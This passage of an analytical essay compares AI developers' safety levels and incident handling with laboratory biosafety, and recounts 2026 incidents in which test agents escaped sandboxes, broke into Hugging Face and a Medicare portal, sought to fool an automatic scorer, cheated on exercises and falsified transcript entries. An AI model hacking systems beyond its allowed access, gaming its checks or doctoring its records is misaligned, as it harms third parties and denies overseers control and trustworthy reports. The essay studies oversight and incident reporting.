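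They became more positive on closer study. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards, and it would now report on models it used only internally. They had also doubted that it would ever pause. The first version of its rules let the company loosen them only in an extreme emergency, but the second allowed this if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they preferred honesty about the company's limits to a commitment it would not keep.

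Others lost trust in Anthropic. Williams and Freund understood this, because the company had let people believe the commitment was binding. They also found that Anthropic was still mostly "grading its own homework".

### What else the biosafety manual offers

Anthropic borrowed the idea of levels, but proposals to adapt the BMBL, the standard American biosafety manual, for AI put more weight on its method of assessing risk. In that method, laboratory staff assess the hazards, consult an outside expert, check that people have the necessary skills and keep reviewing the assessment. An AI company could do the same for each model and each new use of it.

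The BMBL also summarises the hazards of particular microbes and recommends precautions for handling them. AI developers publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, but each company writes its own. More than 200 experts from government, scientific societies and elsewhere contributed to the BMBL, and a similar group could write common guidance for AI. Such guidance might need legal force, because AI researchers, unlike biologists, do not risk infecting themselves if they ignore it.

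Another recommendation is to choose stricter safeguards when there is too little evidence to judge the risk. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it applied ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether its model needed them.

### Developers build a model before they can classify it

A laboratory usually knows which microbe it is about to receive and can prepare the right room, whereas an AI developer finds out what a model can do by testing it during and after training. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while its own higher levels were for systems nobody had built.

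The difference is smaller than it looks, because biologists also work with things they do not understand. The university group that Evans and Silbey studied made a virus whose effects on people were unknown, and handled it under a stricter version of BSL-2. AI developers can be just as cautious. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

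That rule depends on good tests, and a test may miss an ability the model has. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of the policy that some of its 2024 evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much, but the CDC's anthrax scientists also trusted a test that was too weak. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher, and its assessments were more subjective than it liked.

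The comparison fits even less well for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company can meet in two ways. The first still depends on what its models can do, since they would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second depends on whether Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to scaling up a model by a factor of 9, a year at twice the speed is equivalent to a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

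On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that Anthropic had judged the day before that its newest model had not met the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, but biosafety levels have no equivalent of the first judgement, because they apply to particular work in a particular room. A closer parallel is deciding how much dangerous research a country should do in total, which no US agency was responsible for in 2009. Anthropic seems to have recognised the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is planning a separate policy on the pace of development.

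### A pathogen does not study its container

Successive barriers can give less protection against an AI system than against a microbe, because an AI system that gets past one barrier may find a password that opens the next. Microbes evolve, but they do not look for a way out, and a virus that leaks from a safety cabinet has gained nothing that helps it get past the room's airflow.

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Anthropic's policy also warns that advanced systems might manipulate the evidence people use to assess them. Damaged anthrax spores can mislead a test by growing late, but the delay does not depend on whether they are being tested.

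Biology has some experience with intelligent adversaries. People can steal pathogens, so the select agent rules require background checks. Computer security has much more experience with such adversaries. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) considered several industries that rely on layers of defence and found cybersecurity an especially rich source of ideas for AI. They proposed, among other things, cataloguing the methods attackers use so that developers could check their defences against each one.

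Their catalogue would cover people who attack AI models or misuse them. Developers would also need to treat the model itself as a possible attacker, because a system that can plan is better compared to an untrustworthy employee than to a virus. The containment failures of 2026 make this a practical concern. Anthropic's current policy addresses it to some extent, with a plan to monitor all critical development work for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

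### AI models leave the laboratory

Biosafety levels protect people from work that stays inside a building. AI companies give the public access to their models, so half of Anthropic's original system, the deployment measures, had no counterpart in biosafety levels.

Biologists sometimes make dangerous material safe and then send it out, as the Army's laboratory at Dugway tried to do with anthrax, and this is a closer parallel to releasing a model. A developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, but the model keeps much of the underlying knowledge. Users can get around these safeguards with cleverly worded requests even though the developer judged the model safe to release, much as Dugway's customers received live anthrax that had been certified as dead.

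Dugway's mistakes suggest that developers should test safeguards hard and treat every failure as evidence about the whole method. An AI company has the big advantage of being able to correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it loses this advantage if it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

### The developer wrote its own levels

Most American laboratories follow the biosafety levels in the BMBL, a manual written by the CDC and the NIH, and those with select agents must also meet legal requirements. Anthropic wrote its own levels and can change them with its board's approval. It has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, while the BMBL has had six editions since 1984.

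Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, and many of the changes were minor. But a company that writes its own rules can relax them just as they start to matter. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasonably explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. A laboratory with an equally good argument for relaxing BSL-3 would have to persuade someone else before doing so.

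The contrast with biology is easy to exaggerate. Most American biosafety standards are voluntary, and the CDC runs its own laboratories. AI policies are also moving towards law. Williams and Freund note that legislation in California, New York and the European Union has built on them.

Anthropic's argument about competition also resembles one made by critics of the American restrictions on virus research, who warned that stopping careful work could leave people less safe. They may be right, but a virologist who agrees with them still cannot exempt an experiment from the rules, whereas Anthropic could act on its argument by rewriting its own policy.

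### What can levels do without inspectors?

Even without outside enforcement, safety levels can change what a company does. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic's models would have been easier to misuse for weapons without the policy. Making them more resistant required help from many departments with other priorities, and ASL-3 gave those departments a common goal. He was less sure that the goal deserved so much effort, and worried that the focus on protecting model weights had drawn attention away from duller security improvements.

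A penalty can work even if nobody expects to use it. The threat to close laboratories worked this way at the university that Basbug and colleagues studied, and Anthropic's commitment to pause may have had a similar effect while the company was preparing for ASL-3. But Karnofsky found the goals for ASL-4 so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared. Nobody at Anthropic knew how to protect a model from a determined government in the time available, whereas a professor can fix a list of violations within weeks.

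Without inspection, outsiders cannot tell from a safety level whether a company has judged its own models correctly. The automated research threshold is an example. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and helped to devise these policies in 2023, saw the unredacted report. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

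When an estimate is that close to the threshold, honest people can disagree, and a company's interests can easily sway its judgement. An outside reviewer helps, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check them.

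Inspection would not catch every problem, as Dugway showed, where inspectors never reviewed the method that was failing. Evaluators who work inside a company might notice more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with outside evaluators in this way, and he proposes legislation that would include such evaluators along with testing and audits. The evaluators at Anthropic are there under a voluntary commitment, so unlike the select agent programme, they have no legal power to stop the work.

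## Do the AI containment failures of 2026 resemble laboratory accidents?

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this. Some of its staff had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on July 5 did not know what those signs meant, and testing resumed. The CDC handled its 2014 flu accident in much the same way.

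Other AI containment failures of 2026 also resemble laboratory accidents, mainly because the people affected heard about them late. But AI companies can stop work faster than universities, and they have fewer accident-reporting duties than laboratories that handle select agents.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The systems were agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and tried to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report from the same day give the following sequence:

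| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
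| July 5 | A shared software service had crashed, and agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew of |
| July 7 | No sign of further trouble | Resumed the tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
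| July 20 | Evidence connected the agents to the intrusion | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

OpenAI reported that between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week later, and only because agents had also broken into its own research network. Hugging Face might soon have worked it out anyway, since its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

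### How the warnings got lost

The CDC's senior leaders learned of the contaminated flu sample more than six weeks after a team leader confirmed the problem. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the incident of July 5. Unclear categories contributed in both cases. The CDC's guidance did not state that an unauthorised transfer counted as a release, and OpenAI concluded that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents.

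The CDC's investigators asked why the team leader had not reported the problem, and published the answer. OpenAI did not disclose in its August reports whom the internal team told in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained none of the employees' reasoning and few of the models' own words. OpenAI quoted the agents at length in its blog post, but did not explain its staff's decisions there either.

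The June 27 decision is the hardest to understand, because the responders already knew about the message board. One possible reason is that a hacking test produces suspicious activity even when it goes as planned. Dugway's staff had similarly come to treat live anthrax in irradiated batches as routine.

OpenAI's security team responded quickly to the crash. By July 6 it had blocked the routes it knew the agents had used and warned the software's developer about the flaw. But testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route. The CDC had made the same kind of narrow repair in 2006, when it responded to a bad shipment by adding checks for anthrax DNA but not for other extracts.

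OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since adjusted its monitoring to detect the kinds of behaviour it found in this incident. Similarly, the smallpox laboratory in Birmingham had a safety cabinet that worked well, but its staff did some of their riskiest work outside it.

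Biosafety rules require more protection as work becomes more dangerous, but OpenAI tested its models with fewer safeguards than its products have. It wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it relied on the sandbox instead. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during these tests.

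Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the two employees, the company added no further precautions.

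Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes older security concerns, which employees took to OpenAI's leaders and board, starting before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The people in both stories are mostly anonymous, but the New York Times saw the emails. 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, includes a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for reporting them and has slowed some of its AI development.

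Investigators find missed warnings after almost every kind of accident, partly because they know by then what to look for. These parallels therefore do not prove that an AI company is more like a laboratory than like a refinery. The June 27 decision to let the run continue is better evidence of a resemblance to exploratory research, if the responders made it because they had no clear idea of what normal behaviour looked like.

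### Late news for the people affected

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government first heard from OpenAI 84 days later, on September 10.

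OpenAI discovered the breach about two months later, in mid-August, while reviewing older tests and training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It then took almost four weeks to notify the Australian agency responsible, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a minor site that draws on the Guardian and other outlets, gives these dates. It also reports that the agency read the email on September 11 but waited until September 15 to tell the country's cybersecurity authority and until September 22 to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays by the Australian government.

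OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its first findings sooner. American laboratories, by contrast, must report a release of a select agent immediately, even if they do not yet know how it happened.

OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach resembles the freezer searches of 2002, in which universities found anthrax and plague that nobody had been tracking. OpenAI found the breach because another accident gave it a reason to look. Other companies seem to have looked too. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

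METR had already shown in May that such behaviour was common to the industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report* listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information.

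METR's total, like the counts of laboratory infections, does not give an accident rate. Comparing companies is also hard. 杨 reports that OpenAI has had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, which could mean that its controls are worse or that it searched harder for them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research non-profit, blamed weak controls and careless training, but did not think other companies were much better.

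### An investigation by consent

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclosed the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although the company let them use about $400,000 worth of its AI services for the analysis. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They could describe the terms and indicate whether a cut mattered. One cut they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

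The period examined excluded the first warnings in May and the alert of July 19. It included the alert of June 27 and the crash, but all seven agreed questions were about the models and the test. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were out of scope. Outsiders therefore checked what the agents did, but the public's information about what the staff did comes mainly from OpenAI's own statements and the accounts of anonymous employees.

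Investigators still learned that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, which they believed would detect that they had cheated on their exercises. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents had already found a way to produce them.

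Wijk and colleagues also noted that, by the designers' estimate, roughly 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym targets cannot be attacked in the way the exercise requires. Agents with impossible tasks searched much more widely for ways to cheat. An outside reviewer might have asked beforehand what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task. The CDC's anthrax experiment also went ahead without outside review.

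The investigators could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems, so they asked OpenAI for data and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. Many were far too long to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

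Soon after the attack became public, METR argued that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved and analyse the training data, The Decoder reported, but the agreement with OpenAI allowed neither. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues did establish the gist of the instructions, which was that the agents had to use one specific weakness and would fail if they used another.

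Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Writing in the Guardian, they proposed a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, an investigation would open only after a defined trigger and would have to stick to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and the agency could bring in outside experts such as METR.

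The laboratory record supports the proposal. After foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright, investigators independent of both organisations there pointed to the site as the source within four days. The Chemical Safety Board already has similar powers after chemical accidents, but biology still lacks an investigator like the one proposed for AI.

OpenAI may have to hand over evidence before any such agency exists. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, according to Sabin, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. But they investigate whether someone broke the law, which may discourage employees from talking freely. Still, the best account of Sheharbano Sangji's death at UCLA came from a criminal investigation, so such an inquiry can explain an accident well if the investigators understand the work.

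The European Union might also act, since its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the breach.

### Is virology better regulated?

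In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retold the year's AI incidents as virus leaks. In her parody, a laboratory's viruses infect a competitor and then the government of Australia, while the public wonders why nobody steps in. Real virologists, she wrote, answer to their institutions, must follow local, federal and sometimes international rules, and "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

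Rasmussen is right that the government has more control over dangerous viruses than over AI models. The Federal Select Agent Program can suspend a laboratory's work, as it did at Texas A&M and at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick. OpenAI itself decided to resume testing on July 7, and it did not need a regulator's approval to restart after the attack.

But she describes biology too favourably. Most American biosafety standards are voluntary, and regulated laboratories have also taken serious risks. Dugway shipped live anthrax for a decade while registered with the select agent programme, and several outside bodies had some responsibility for the smallpox laboratory in Birmingham.

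Texas A&M did not report its *Brucella* infection, and the programme acted only after a campaign group exposed the case. The rules let officials intervene once they knew about a problem, but did not ensure that they found out. The laboratory record therefore supports Rasmussen's complaint about AI better than it supports her confidence in virology. Her parody also makes the AI incidents sound deadlier than they were, since none is known to have injured anyone.

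### What is different inside an AI company

OpenAI could stop its own work in a way that few universities can. The university that Basbug and colleagues studied had never closed a laboratory over safety violations. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on the day of the July 19 alert, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the main model. It later paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI still had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By July 23 staff had reported the whole family of models shut down, but they later found another version and turned it off on July 29.

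A chain of command makes it easier to stop dangerous work, but only if the people at the top want to stop it. Before the attack, OpenAI's hierarchy had worked against safety, because executives overruled employees who raised the concern. The usual problem at universities is instead a professor who ignores the safety office. According to 杨, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the everyday security decisions.

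Laboratory scientists also work under pressure, as the CDC's anthrax and flu teams did, but AI companies have much more money at stake. At these companies, the pressure directly affects safety testing. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a delay in testing can delay the product.

AI incidents also develop much faster. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the rate Hugging Face recorded, agents would take about 150 actions in that time. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody responds.

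Investigators of AI incidents usually have better records than investigators of laboratory accidents. The CDC scientist who contaminated the flu sample had kept no notes, whereas OpenAI's agents left transcripts of their actions and reasoning. But agents can tamper with these records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The ones they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Laboratory staff can also falsify records, as some did at Dugway, but in AI incidents the system being contained can do so itself.

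### What would reporting laws and auditors change?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. They have 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

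Under the California law, most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies, because the agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they were trying to fool people.

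Even if the law applied, a 15-day limit would not have made OpenAI disclose the Hugging Face attack sooner, because the company went public a day after making the connection. In the Medicare case, the limit would have cut about a week and a half from the 84 days, and the report would have gone to California rather than Australia. The deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, and most of the delay came before discovery.

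Outside auditors might help with that earlier stage. A good auditor could have discovered before July that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests, and could have asked who received the warnings. But an auditor's success depends on what the company reveals and what the auditor chooses to examine, as the inspections at Dugway showed. An auditor without legal powers could also find a dangerous test but be unable to stop it.

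It is unclear whether anyone has studied status and compliance inside an AI company, as Basbug and colleagues did at a university. The reports about OpenAI show executives putting release dates ahead of precautions, but not whether the company's most valued researchers break more rules than their colleagues or face fewer consequences. To find out, someone, such as an outside auditor, would need to check every team against the same rules and record the results.
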